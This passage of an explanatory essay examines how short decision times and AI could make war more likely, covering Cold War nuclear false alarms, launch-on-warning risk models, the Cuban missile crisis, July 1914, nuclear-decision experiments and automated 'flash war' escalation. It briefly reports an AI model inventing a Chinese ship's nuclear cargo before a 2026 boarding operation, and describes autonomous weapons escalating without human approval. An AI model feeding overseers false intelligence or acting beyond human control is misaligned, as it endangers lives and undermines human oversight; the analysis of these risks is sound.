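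Kempkey and colleagues attribute the Cold War record partly to leaders having hours to decide and to patrons keeping some distance from the forces they supported. They worry that autonomous weapons and closer intelligence sharing could remove both protections. But proxies also let a great power pursue limited aims without fighting its rival directly. Russia used them this way in eastern Ukraine from 2014, and its confrontation with NATO became much more severe only after it invaded openly in 2022.

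In the second pathway, relations between the great powers sour, partly because states change alliances. Military governments in the Sahel, for instance, expelled French forces and turned to Russian paramilitaries. Rivals may be tempted to test the new patrons' unproven commitments. AI could make this worse by faking convincing evidence of provocations, although tools that trace the origin of images may help governments expose the fakes.

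The third pathway is that local wars serve as testing grounds for weapons. One Ukrainian AI system flags about 12,000 Russian targets a week in drone footage, and China supplies an estimated 80 per cent of the critical electronics in Russian drones. Other armed forces see what works and buy more of it. Kempkey and colleagues are nearly certain that local wars speed up the spread of military AI, but consider it an open question whether this makes great-power war more likely. Cheap drones have inflicted very heavy losses on massed tank attacks in Ukraine, which suggests that the new weapons may favour defenders.

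### Grievances from competition over AI

Competition over AI has already added to the quarrel between the United States and China. In October 2022 the American government restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment to China, and tightened the rules a year later. It said the controls were meant to keep the technology from China's armed forces. The Chinese government called them an attempt to hold back China's development, and later restricted exports of gallium, germanium and rare earths, which chipmakers and arms manufacturers need.

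This looks much like an issue spiral, in which each government takes the other's precaution as evidence of hostility. But the dispute has also led to bargaining. In late 2025 the two governments suspended some of their restrictions as part of a trade truce. A longer list of disputes makes this kind of deal possible, since each side can make concessions on one issue in return for concessions on another.

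Taiwan is the most dangerous part of this dispute. China's claim to the island is decades older than the AI race, but Taiwan now makes most of the world's most advanced chips. Dependence on those chips is well documented, but any claim about how it affects the risk of war is a forecast. This dependence gives the United States another reason to defend the island, and it gives both sides a reason to avoid a war that would probably wreck the factories. Export controls may weaken China's reason to avoid war, because the fewer Taiwanese chips China can buy, the less it would lose if production stopped.

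Espionage is another grievance. In 2024, for example, American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing the company's AI secrets while secretly working with Chinese firms. But rival states have long spied on each other and rarely go to war over it. Spying may matter more as a reason for distrust, or if it makes a government believe it is about to lose its lead.

Sabotage of a rival's AI projects is still mainly a prediction, although Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang have proposed threatening it as a deterrent. The closest precedent is Stuxnet, the computer program that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges around 2010. It did not start a war, but Iran had no nuclear weapons and was much weaker than the states widely believed to be responsible.

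Large-scale job loss from AI is also a forecast, as is any violence that might follow. Fearon and Laitin's results suggest that rich states with capable police forces would be unlikely to face civil war over job loss. Buhaug and colleagues' results suggest the danger would be greater if the losses fell mainly on one ethnic group. Job loss would probably make war between states more likely only if governments blamed it on a foreign rival, or became more willing to take risks abroad because they were unpopular at home.

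## How short warning time makes a false alarm dangerous

Rivals with grievances and large arsenals have reason to expect an attack, and their warning systems sometimes give false alarms. How long leaders have to discover the mistake depends mainly on the distance and speed of the enemy's weapons.

A bomber takes many hours to fly between Russia and the United States, and its commanders can recall it on the way. An intercontinental ballistic missile takes about 30 minutes, and nobody can recall it. Marsh (1985), in *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, gives 4 to 15 minutes for a missile from a Soviet submarine near the American coast. Neighbouring countries may have as little time. Delhi and Islamabad are a little under 700 kilometres apart, and a missile fired that far at the most efficient angle spends about six minutes in free flight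 (the square root of twice the distance divided by gravity). Including the powered ascent, the whole flight takes roughly seven minutes.

### From detection to a launch order

Marsh also timed each step of the American response as it stood in the 1980s. A satellite detects the heat of a rocket motor, and within about two minutes the system has estimated where the missile came from and which way it is heading. Half a minute later, computers label it a threat or not. Ground radar must then find the missile itself, which takes until 5.5 to 9.5 minutes after launch, depending on the missile's path. The commander of the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint American and Canadian command that runs the warning system, takes about another half minute to tell the president whether confidence in the warning is high or low.

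Launching missiles in reply takes at least three minutes, because crews have to decode the order, check it and unlock the weapons. Marsh thinks six minutes is more realistic, to allow for shock and confusion. The president gets whatever time is left:

| Radar confirmation and launch procedure | Intercontinental missile, 30-minute flight | Submarine missile, 12-minute flight |
|---|---|---|
| Early confirmation, 3-minute launch | 21 minutes | 3 minutes |
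| Late confirmation, 3-minute launch | 17 minutes | none |
| Early confirmation, 6-minute launch | 18 minutes | none |
| Late confirmation, 6-minute launch | 14 minutes | none |

On the same schedule, a country that enemy missiles could reach in seven minutes would have no time to confirm an attack and launch before the first missile landed.

While the sensors are working, officers confer in up to three stages. Duty officers first hold a missile display conference. If the threat looks possible, they call a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior commanders. The president joins only at the last stage, a missile attack conference.

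American radars of the early 1960s gave about 15 minutes' warning of an attack, and the satellites that followed gave 25 to 30, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents. But from the late 1960s, Soviet submarines began to patrol near the American coast, and much of the extra warning time did not apply to their missiles.

### Why some states would fire before impact

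Launch on warning means firing nuclear missiles when sensors indicate an attack, before any warhead lands. Its main attraction is that missiles in fixed silos and their command centres may not survive a first strike. A 1968 history of Strategic Air Command, which ran America's bombers and land-based missiles, suggested that firing on warning was the best military answer to Soviet submarines. The National Security Archive (2019) published parts of that history with records of how the option entered American war plans under Presidents Carter and Reagan. The option may also help deter an attack, because an attacker gains less from hitting silos that could already be empty.

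Leaders who fire on less evidence are less likely to lose their missiles to a real attack but more likely to start a war by mistake. Marsh therefore distinguishes between firing when one kind of sensor indicates an attack and waiting until both satellites and radar do. Serious false alarms had occurred about once a year, so she estimated that under a single-sensor policy the president could have to decide whether to launch nearly once a year.

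Under the two-sensor policy, she estimated that an accidental war would require two false alarms within 27 minutes of each other. At one alarm a year, this would happen about once in 19,500 years. But she assumed the two failures would be independent. A fault in the computer that combines the data could mimic warnings from both sensors at once, and both sensors would detect a harmless rocket because it is a real object.

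### Alarms that outlast the deadline

The effect of a shorter deadline is easiest to see in a simple model. Suppose that alarms arrive at random at a rate of λ a year, take m minutes on average to resolve, and leave leaders T minutes to decide. Suppose also that resolution times follow an exponential distribution, so that an open alarm is equally likely to end in the next minute however long it has lasted. The yearly rate of alarms still open at the deadline is then

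λ exp(−T/m)

If there are 5 alarms a year and each takes an average of 3 minutes to resolve, a 15-minute deadline leaves about 0.03 alarms a year unresolved, or one every 30 years. A 6-minute deadline leaves about 0.7 a year, twenty times as many. These numbers are only illustrative. With the same 3-minute average, the formula shows that losing 2.1 minutes of decision time doubles the number of unresolved alarms, as would doubling the total number of alarms. Whatever the average, halving the time it takes to resolve an alarm helps as much as doubling the deadline.

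An open alarm does not have to lead to a launch, because leaders can decide to wait. If they launched in one such case out of a thousand, 0.7 open alarms a year would lead to one mistaken launch in about 1,500 years.

The exponential distribution also matters a great deal, because only the few alarms that last unusually long are dangerous. If alarm lengths were spread evenly between zero and six minutes, the average would still be three minutes, but no alarm would outlast a six-minute deadline.

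### The chance of a severe false alarm in a crisis

Michael Wallace, whose earlier study started the argument over whether arms races lead to war, later studied how war could start by accident. In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) modelled the steps between a warning and a launch and found that there would be almost no time for a decision unless the superpowers adopted launch on warning. They thought both sides would feel forced to adopt it in a serious crisis. Using NORAD's records, they estimated about a 50 per cent chance that a lengthy crisis would produce a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack.

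A rough calculation shows how much the danger depends on the time available to resolve an alarm. NORAD held 255 missile display conferences about possible threats in 1983. At that rate, there would be about 21 in a 30-day crisis. If each alarm took 3.5 minutes on average to resolve, the chance that at least one would still be unresolved at the deadline would be 7 per cent with a 20-minute deadline, about 50 per cent with 12 minutes and 98 per cent with 6 minutes.

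NORAD held 999 missile display conferences between 1977 and 1983, but only six threat assessment conferences. The yearly number of missile display conferences rose sixfold, which Marsh attributed to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new rules about when to confer. Marsh also objected to an earlier model by Sennott and Crissey, which counted every missile display conference as a false alarm and assumed that an unresolved alarm would automatically lead to retaliation.

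Wallace was nevertheless right to concentrate on crises, because the same alarm is more believable during one. Suppose that serious false alarms come once a year and a real attack once in a thousand years. When an alarm sounds on an ordinary day, the odds are about a thousand to one that it is false. Now suppose that leaders in a month-long crisis think there is a 10 per cent chance of attack. The chance of a false alarm in that month is only about 8 per cent, so they would judge an alarm slightly more likely to be real than false.

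*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) quotes the nuclear scholar Bruce Blair, who wrote that NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radar and intelligence about the enemy's intentions. Any two of the three were enough for high confidence that an attack was under way. When intelligence already pointed towards war, one faulty sensor could therefore be enough to produce that confidence. In a crisis, NORAD was also prepared to treat the unexplained failure of a sensor as a sign of attack.

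### An estimate of the yearly risk

Barrett and colleagues went on to estimate the chance that the United States or Russia would launch in response to a false alarm in any given year. They chose ranges for the inputs instead of single values, then ran the model 10,000 times with different combinations. The main inputs were:

| Input | Range |
|---|---|
| Chance of a US–Russian crisis | 0 to 6 per cent a year, most likely 2 |
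| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days |
| Lower-level alarms in each country | 43 to 255 a year |
| Serious alarms | none or two a year |
| Average time to resolve a lower-level alarm | 1 to 6 minutes, most likely 3.5 |
| Time to decide, intercontinental missile | 2 to 25.5 minutes |
| Time to decide, submarine missile | 0 to 5.5 minutes |

The median estimate of the risk was 0.9 per cent a year, and the mean was 2 per cent. If leaders would believe an alarm only during a crisis, the median fell to 0.3 per cent and the mean to 1 per cent. By the mean figures, about half the risk comes from crises, although the inputs imply that the two countries would spend less than 0.2 per cent of the time in one. In this model, a day of crisis is therefore several hundred times as dangerous as an ordinary day.

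When both countries moved their submarines so far away that their missiles would take as long to arrive as intercontinental ones, the median risk fell from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent. If launches were possible only in a crisis, moving the submarines cut the risk tenfold. Taking both countries' missiles off alert half the time, with neither country able to tell when the other's were off, roughly halved the risk.

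These results depend heavily on how often a leader would fire in response to a false alarm, and there is almost no evidence about that. Barrett and colleagues knew of one case in which a leader considered firing because of a false alarm, and that leader did not fire. From this case, their statistical method gives an average chance of one in three that a leader would fire in calm times. They had no cases from a crisis, so they treated every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which gives an average of one in two. Many people would find both figures far too high. If the real chance in calm times is one in a thousand, the risk from false alarms in calm times is more than 300 times smaller than they estimated.

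The 90 per cent range for the yearly risk is 0.02 to 7 per cent, and Barrett and colleagues advise readers to rely on the ranges and trends more than on any single figure. Decision times and the share of warnings that involve submarine missiles were among the inputs that most affected the estimate. The alarm counts are more than forty years old because NORAD stopped publishing them in the mid-1980s.

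### November 1979

On 9 November 1979, test software simulating a mass Soviet attack got into the live warning display at NORAD. Defence Secretary Harold Brown described the incident to President Carter in an account attached to Odom's memo *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. Within a minute, officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed that the satellites and radars, which were working normally, had detected no missiles. A threat assessment conference ruled the attack false in less than six minutes, and nobody called a missile attack conference.

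By then, ten fighters had taken off, and so had the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war, without the president aboard. Brown wrote that nuclear forces had not gone to a higher state of alert. But he was defending a system he was responsible for, and documents later released by the National Security Archive make the episode look worse. According to them, the screens showed 1,400 missiles, and NORAD concluded eight minutes after the warning that an attack was under way. Officers elsewhere may well have known by then that the warning was false, but two of the most important participants seem to have disagreed for longer than Brown's account suggests.

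### June 1980

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine missiles heading for the United States, and 18 seconds later it showed more. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. In their report *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) traced the fault to a chip in NORAD's communications equipment. NORAD constantly sent messages reporting zero missiles to keep its lines open, and the chip had replaced some of the zeros with twos.

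Officers at all the command posts decided within minutes that the data were wrong, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and the displays at different posts showed different attacks. Closing the incident took longer. According to a minute-by-minute account released by the National Security Archive, false figures reached the Pentagon's display 12 minutes after the first one appeared at Strategic Air Command. The Pentagon's duty officer then called a conference, during which the screen showed 220 intercontinental missiles that had supposedly already landed. The conference became a threat assessment, so the Pacific airborne command post took off.

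The fault came back on 6 June while NORAD was trying to reproduce it, and bomber crews started their engines again. Brown later told Carter that engineers could not make the suspect chip fail in tests. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had been nowhere near starting a nuclear war.

In a well-known story, Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, was one minute from calling the president about 2,200 incoming missiles when he learned that the alarm was false. Robert Gates, a former White House aide, dated this to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to June 1980. Because the date is uncertain, the other details may also be unreliable.

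### September 1983 and January 1995

There is less public evidence about the Soviet and Russian alarms. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that the alarm was false. He later explained he did not fully trust the new system and did not expect an American attack to begin with only five missiles. The satellites had probably mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket exhaust. The incident ended within minutes, and most of what we know about it comes from Petrov's interviews.

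Barrett and colleagues judge that this alarm was roughly equivalent to an American threat assessment conference that went no further. But it came when Soviet leaders believed the United States was seeking the ability to strike first, according to a secret American review described in The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015). Someone who shared that belief might have taken five missiles for the start of an attack.

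On 25 January 1995, Russian radar detected a large rocket off northern Norway that resembled a submarine-launched American Trident missile. The rocket was carrying instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin, and the alarm ended within minutes, when it became clear that the rocket was heading away from Russia. This is the only case Barrett and colleagues found in which a leader explicitly considered an immediate nuclear response. Unlike the other three alarms, it involved a real rocket, so a second kind of sensor could not have shown that the alarm was false.

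### Whether the record is reassuring

No false alarm has ever led to a nuclear launch. *The Hazards of Operations Involving Nuclear Weapons during the Cold War* concludes that none of the period's alarms posed a large danger of accidental war. But the absence of a launch rules out only the highest estimates of the risk. Barrett and colleagues calculated that 37 years without a launch was hard to reconcile with a yearly chance above 8 per cent, and the years since then lower that limit to about 6 per cent. A risk of 5 per cent a year would still be consistent with the record, and it would make a launch within 14 years more likely than not.

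Near misses can be used as evidence that the warning system is safe or that it is dangerous. Brown took the events of November 1979 as proof that the system corrects its errors before they spread. Marshall Shulman, an adviser at the State Department, thought officials had become complacent about false alerts. We can learn more by asking what caught each mistake and whether it would work in worse conditions. In 1979 and 1980, sensor data that reached several command posts by separate routes exposed the mistakes, and that data would probably have been available in a crisis too. In 1983, the mistake was caught largely because one officer doubted the warning, and another officer might have passed it on.

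The political scientist Scott Sagan points out that the 1979 and 1980 alarms would have been more dangerous if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same time, because the sensors would then have detected real launches. Such a coincidence was plausible. In March 1980, Soviet crews fired four submarine missiles in an exercise, and the apparent path of one was enough on its own to trigger a threat assessment conference.

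Precautions on one side may also set off alarms on the other. If Soviet officers had seen American bombers preparing to take off in June 1980, they might have raised their own alert, and the Americans could have taken that as confirmation that the attack was real. When journalists asked the Pentagon about such a chain reaction, an official would only say that he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones. The simple model leaves this out because it treats every alarm as independent.

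The best reason to doubt that short warning time is so dangerous is that some states do not need to act within it. A country with missile submarines hidden at sea can retaliate even if it does not launch its silo-based missiles in time. Its leaders can therefore wait until the supposed missiles should have landed, when they will know for certain whether the attack was real. Marsh saw a similar benefit in slow conferences, since an attack that was due in 10 minutes and has not arrived after 15 is probably not real.

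Wallace told Peace Magazine in 1986 that command systems able to survive an attack would let a leader suggest waiting and be taken seriously. Submarines alone are not enough if the people authorised to give them orders may be dead in ten minutes. Waiting is also harder for a state that keeps most of its weapons on land within a few minutes' flight of its rival.

### Hypersonic weapons and new sensors

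Hypersonic glide vehicles, which Russia and China have deployed, ride up on a rocket and then steer through the upper atmosphere. Ordinary ballistic missiles already travel at hypersonic speed for most of an intercontinental flight, so gliders do not shorten it much. Satellites can still see the rocket's launch, but the glider flies lower than a ballistic warhead, so the curve of the Earth hides it from ground radar for longer. If radar confirmed an attack after 20 minutes instead of 9.5, the president's 17 minutes in Marsh's timeline would shrink to about 6.5. The president would be more tempted to act on satellite data alone, and the target would be harder to predict because the glider can turn.

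Satellites that follow a missile after its motor burns out could restore some of the lost time. Better software may also identify false alarms sooner. Agahi (2026) reports in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that Northrop Grumman has been developing a program that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile. Such tools bring their own risks when they rely on AI. In the simple model, cutting the average time to resolve an alarm from 3 minutes to 2 reduces the number of alarms still unresolved after 6 minutes from 0.7 to 0.25 a year. More sensitive sensors may raise more alarms, as they did in the early 1980s, but doubling the number of alarms would only bring that figure up to 0.5.

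New satellites help only if they keep working during a conflict. *Escalation through Entanglement* warns that non-nuclear weapons increasingly threaten warning and command systems that serve both conventional and nuclear forces. An enemy might attack a satellite only to keep its own conventional missiles from being detected, but the country that lost the satellite could mistake this for the start of a nuclear attack and would have less information to check whether it was.

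## How leaders decide when time is short

A false alarm may leave a president a few minutes to decide, but most crises last for days or weeks. Leaders use that time to check facts, look for new options, consult people who may disagree with them, and exchange signals with the other side.

As the deadline shrinks, leaders tend to lose the chance to exchange signals first, because two governments have to deliberate one after the other. If each needs 12 hours to read a message, agree on an answer and send it, a week allows seven exchanges and a day allows one. Leaders usually lose the chance to develop new options next, because staff have to work out whether a plan is possible before anyone can choose it. Consultation can shrink from a series of meetings to one conference call. Checking facts can remain possible the longest where sensors do it. In Marsh's timetable, a president with three minutes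 left would still hear whether radar had confirmed the attack, but could only choose from plans that other people had written long before.

Checking an intelligence report can take much longer. According to a CNN story retold in Toyo Keizai's *米中AI覇権競争には軍事衝突のリスクが潜んでいた*, American troops set off in spring 2026 to board a Chinese ship that was supposedly carrying parts for nuclear weapons. Minutes before the operation, an official found that an AI model had invented the cargo, so the check would have come too late if the operation had started slightly earlier.

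### The Cuban missile crisis

On the morning of 16 October 1962, President John F. Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. He and most of his advisers at first favoured an air strike, and they spent much of that day discussing how many targets to hit besides the missiles. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, raised the idea of a blockade that evening, but it had little support. By 18 October opinion had moved towards a blockade, and Kennedy chose it on 20 October.

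Several things had changed in those four days. The air force could not promise to destroy every missile, so a strike might leave some that could still be fired at American cities. Some advisers objected that a surprise attack on a small country would look like Pearl Harbor. Others turned the blockade from a vague idea into a workable plan that would stop only weapons and keep the air strike in reserve.

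Kennedy announced the blockade on 22 October. Over the next six days he and Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, exchanged ten letters, while their representatives also talked in secret. They reached a deal that neither leader had proposed at the start. Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles in return for a public promise that the United States would not invade Cuba and a private one that it would take its own missiles out of Turkey.

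An air strike on Cuba would have been more dangerous than its supporters realised. The Soviet Union had about 40,000 troops there, several times the American estimate, and American officials did not know that these troops had nuclear warheads for short-range weapons. A strike would have killed many of the troops and might have led to an American invasion that the Soviets resisted with nuclear weapons.

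Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours "would have been quite different and filled with far more risks". The record of the first day supports this. However, he was not a neutral witness, and he sounds more warlike in recordings of the meetings than in his memoir. The extra time also did not persuade everyone, since the military chiefs still wanted an air strike after the president had chosen a blockade.

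Kennedy had time to change his mind largely because Khrushchev did not know that the Americans had found the missiles in Cuba. If the news had leaked on the first day, Kennedy would have had to respond in public before he had a plan. The time leaders have in a crisis therefore depends on secrecy as well as the speed of weapons.

### The same crisis in 31 hours

In a Forethought paper warning that technology could outrun institutions, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse imagine the discoveries and political changes of 1925 to 2025 packed into ten years. They calculate that the thirteen days of the Cuban missile crisis would have shrunk to 31 hours. President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Vasili Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer, would have had less than an hour to talk a submarine captain who wrongly believed war had begun out of firing a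 nuclear torpedo.

As in Richardson's equations, none of this would matter if everything sped up equally, because leaders could then deliberate as much in the 31 hours as they did in the thirteen days. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this, but they worry that people do not think, learn or come to trust each other any faster when technology improves, and that many institutions keep fixed schedules. They suggest imagining that the century's technology arrives at its normal pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

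If the six days after Kennedy's announcement in 1962 had been compressed into about 14 hours, but each letter had still taken as long to write and deliver, Kennedy and Khrushchev would have had time for one letter instead of ten. Faster communications would help, but most of the delay in a serious exchange comes from people deciding what to say. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect advanced AI advisers to help too, though they think human brains and institutions would still limit the pace of good decisions.

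The thought experiment does not establish that crises will speed up. Kennedy's deadline depended on how quickly Soviet crews could finish the missile sites and how long his officials could keep the secret. New technology would shorten such a deadline if it sped up construction, but could lengthen it if it improved surveillance. The missiles had begun arriving in Cuba about a month before an American spy plane photographed them, so better surveillance might have given Kennedy several more weeks.

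Statistics on past crises are not much help in measuring the effect of time pressure. The International Crisis Behavior project, the main database of crises since 1918, counts a confrontation as a crisis only if leaders believe they have limited time to respond, so it has no comparison group of leaders who felt no time pressure. It records how long governments took to respond, which is different from how long they had. A government that has already decided to fight may respond quickly, so quick responses could be correlated with escalation without causing it.

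### What people do under a deadline

Experiments can vary the deadline while keeping everything else the same. In 1986 the psychologists Peter Carnevale and Edward Lawler had pairs of people bargain over several issues at once. When each person pursued their own gain, time pressure led to more failed negotiations and worse results for the pair. When both were trying to cooperate, time pressure did no harm. Rival governments are closer to the self-interested pairs, and the deals they would miss are trades between issues, like the one that settled the Cuban missile crisis.

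Martin Kocher, Julius Pahlke and Stefan Trautmann found in 2013 that time pressure made people more cautious when they could only lose, and did not change how they gambled when they could only gain. But the amounts at stake were small, and it is unclear whether a president told that missiles are on the way would see waiting or firing as the more cautious choice.

The political scientist Sharon Weiner and the physicist Moritz Kütt put people in roughly that position with a virtual-reality exercise called the Nuclear Biscuit. According to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, they ran it from September to December 2021 with Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington. Each participant played an American president who learns of an incoming attack and has about 15 minutes to decide whether to launch land-based missiles before the attack destroys them. Advisers offered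 three ways to retaliate.

Most participants retaliated. Kütt said in 2021, in an article reposted as ISPR's *'15 minutes to save the world'*, that the great majority chose one of the three options and very few decided not to respond. Riles, in *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, an interview with Weiner, reports that two-thirds launched, even when they had heard that the warning might be false. The two accounts do not fit together well, and two-thirds, the lower figure, is safer to use. Weiner told Riles that participants fell back on familiar military language and tried to protect the missiles instead of asking how to keep people alive.

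Even two-thirds is a worryingly high share, but we cannot tell how much the deadline contributed without knowing how many people launch when they face the same warning and have an hour or a day to think. Students and policy professionals also know that a simulation will kill nobody. A real president would have far more reason to doubt the warning and to fear being wrong.

Another of Weiner's experiments helps explain why so few people declined to launch. She gave some survey participants a list of nuclear strikes with different death tolls, and gave others the same list with an explicit option not to launch. Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* reports that more people held back when the list included that option. Many of them would otherwise have chosen the strike with the fewest deaths. Weiner concludes that they wanted a way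 out but did not think to ask for one.

If that is right, advisers can do some of the deliberating before a crisis. Kennedy's advisers needed days to develop an alternative to bombing, but a president's briefing could list waiting as an option from the start without taking any extra time.

### What extra time cannot fix

Adding options can also make people more willing to use nuclear weapons. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) describes surveys of 2,957 American adults, who read about a war with Iran that the United States was winning at some cost. They could continue the ground war or end it sooner with a nuclear strike on a city. The strike would kill 100,000 civilians in some versions and 2 million in others. Some versions gave no figure for the American deaths expected if the war went on, while others gave figures as high as 40,000.

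*AI doesn’t need ‘superintelligence’ or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026) reports surveys in which 31.6 per cent of participants supported a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 people, and 27.6 per cent supported one that would kill twenty times as many. Paul Slovic, a psychologist who helped run the surveys, calls this psychic numbing, meaning that feelings do not keep pace with the number of victims. When participants later saw both strikes side by side, support for the larger one fell to 5.1 per cent. But total support for using a nuclear weapon rose to 40 per cent, because the smaller strike now looked like the moderate choice.

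These surveys varied the death tolls but not the time people had to answer, so they do not show how haste affects decisions. They suggest that people can misjudge a nuclear decision even with accurate figures and no incoming missiles. An extra hour spent comparing strikes might therefore do harm. Slovic and Herbert Lin, a specialist in cyber policy, argue that AI will worsen these weaknesses by producing warnings, images and reports faster than officials can absorb them. Officials would then have less time to think about each piece of information, even if the deadline stayed the same.

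We should be careful about applying any of this to presidents. *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons* (Kause, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 256 articles published since the Cold War and found many scattered, one-off studies and little agreement on measures. Leaders also have advisers, at least when there is time to consult them. There usually is time when a president is considering using nuclear weapons first, with no attack on the way. Daniel Post, a former nuclear strike adviser to the US military, says in NTI's *Risky Business* that a president could be required to consult the cabinet and military advisers in that case.

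### July 1914

The outbreak of the First World War is the classic case of leaders running out of time. Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, was murdered on 28 June 1914. Austria-Hungary waited 25 days and then gave Serbia 48 hours to accept its demands. Russia ordered general mobilisation on 30 July. The next day Germany gave Russia 12 hours to stop, and on 1 August it declared war on Russia.

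Taylor, in *War by Timetable*, blames the war plans, especially Germany's, for the First World War. Every army depended on railways to reach the front, and a country that mobilised late could face an enemy that was ready first. Germany's plan was the most dangerous because it had no stopping point between mobilising and attacking. Its troops had to seize the Belgian city of Liège within days, whatever diplomats were doing, so on Taylor's account politicians lost control once mobilisation began.

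Germany's mobilization timetable in 1914 limited its choice of which war to fight, but did not force it to go to war. On 1 August the Kaiser, hoping that Britain and France would stay out, told his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to send the whole army east against Russia. Moltke replied that nobody could improvise such a change. By then, Germany was already going to war with Russia.

Herwig says in *The Marne, 1914* that no government even mentioned an unstoppable military timetable when it decided on war. Marc Trachtenberg, a historian and political scientist, also doubts that military pressures overwhelmed diplomacy. In *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), he argues that Russia and France were deceptive about what they were doing, which suggests that they knew how risky it was. He is also astonished at how little thought any of the continental powers gave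 to the terms of a possible settlement. They did not look for a compromise while they still had time, so the final rush cannot fully explain the war.

Trachtenberg adds that governments compromise mainly because they are afraid of war. They therefore have little reason to make concessions until the danger is obvious, and German leaders showed no real interest in a political solution until the very end. If so, the total length of a crisis matters less than the time between when leaders become frightened and when they can no longer turn back. That period lasted most of a week in 1962 but two or three days in 1914. Mobilisation plans helped to make it that short in 1914, so Taylor's point is smaller but still important.

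The political scientist Dale Copeland thinks even this account overstates the timetable's role. He argues that Germany preferred a continental war to a limited punishment of Serbia because it expected Russia to become too strong later, and that Russia and France mobilised only because they had correctly concluded that Germany was about to fight. If Copeland is right, another month of talks would have changed little, because the war came from Germany's preventive motive and not from haste. The historian Stephen Schuker largely agrees with him about Germany.

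Other evidence also counts against a purely mechanical explanation. Earlier Balkan crises had passed without a general war, as the moderator of Cambridge Blog's *Beginning the Great War* (2014) points out, although the armies already relied on railways. Consultation could also still stop a mobilisation, at least when ministers objected early enough. In November 1912 the Tsar ordered one without consulting his ministers, who were furious and demanded that he cancel it, according to a passage by Erik Sass quoted in Samizdata's *The First World War almost starts 2 years early* (2012).

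Leaders may also have felt more rushed than they needed to. Van Evera (1984) notes in *Cult of the Offensive* that before the First World War, Europeans increasingly believed that attackers would have the advantage and that wars would be short. A general who expects to win or lose within weeks will treat a two-day delay as a disaster. The war lasted more than four years, so most such delays mattered much less than the generals thought.

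### When waiting makes things worse

Delay can help the side that is preparing to attack. Austria-Hungary used the weeks after the assassination to secure German support and draft demands it expected Serbia to reject, while other governments did not know how serious the danger was. In 1962, Soviet crews kept working on the missile sites in Cuba while Kennedy's advisers talked, and by 27 October the CIA judged most of the medium-range sites ready for use. An air strike would have been more likely to succeed a week earlier.

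Leaders' positions can harden too. Once Kennedy had publicly demanded that the Soviet Union remove its missiles from Cuba, he could not have accepted them without looking weak. A longer crisis also leaves more time for accidents. On 27 October alone, Soviet forces shot down an American spy plane over Cuba, another American plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and the US Navy dropped practice depth charges near Arkhipov's submarine.

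Suppose that an immediate decision has a 40 per cent chance of being disastrous, and that each day of deliberation halves that chance but adds a 2 per cent risk of an accident that starts a war. The sum of the two risks is 22 per cent after one day, reaches its lowest point of about 11 per cent after four days, and then rises. If the daily risk of an accident is 10 per cent, the total is lowest after one or two days, at about 30 per cent. The first days of deliberation usually help the most, and a very short deadline removes them.

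Deadlines can help end a crisis. On the evening of 27 October 1962, Robert Kennedy told the Soviet ambassador that the United States needed an answer the next day, and the next morning Khrushchev announced that he would withdraw the missiles from Cuba. But by then both governments had spent days learning what the other would accept. Had Kennedy set the same deadline on 16 October, neither government would have had a deal to offer.

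## When machines act faster than people can intervene

A leader with only a few minutes can still decide what to do, but in a "flash war" two automated systems would respond to each other without anyone making a decision. Each response would trigger the next, and people would learn of it afterwards.

Suppose two navies patrol a disputed strait, and each has given its drones and jammers standing rules for dealing with harassment. One navy's drone drifts too close to the other's ship, and the ship jams its signals. The drone's navy has programmed its system to treat jamming as the start of an attack, so the system sends ten more drones, and the ship opens fire on them. Each step follows a rule that some officer approved months earlier, without anyone having approved the whole sequence.

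If each response is 20 per cent more forceful than the last, the exchange is more than ten times as violent after 13 responses. That would take 13 hours if officers spent an hour on each response, which is long enough for either government to telephone the other, but only 13 seconds if machines spent a second on each. If each response were 20 per cent weaker than the last, the exchange would die out at either speed, just as an arms race does in Richardson's equations when reactions are weak enough. Whether the exchange grows therefore depends on the strength of the responses, but at machine speed people have no chance to change the rules while it is growing.

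### The flash crash of 2010

Something similar happened on the American stock market on 6 May 2010. An investment company used a program to sell about $4.1 billion of futures contracts, which are in effect bets on the overall level of share prices. The program aimed to sell at a rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Other firms' high-speed programs bought the contracts and quickly sold them to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the first program sold faster. In one 14-second stretch, the high-speed programs traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200.

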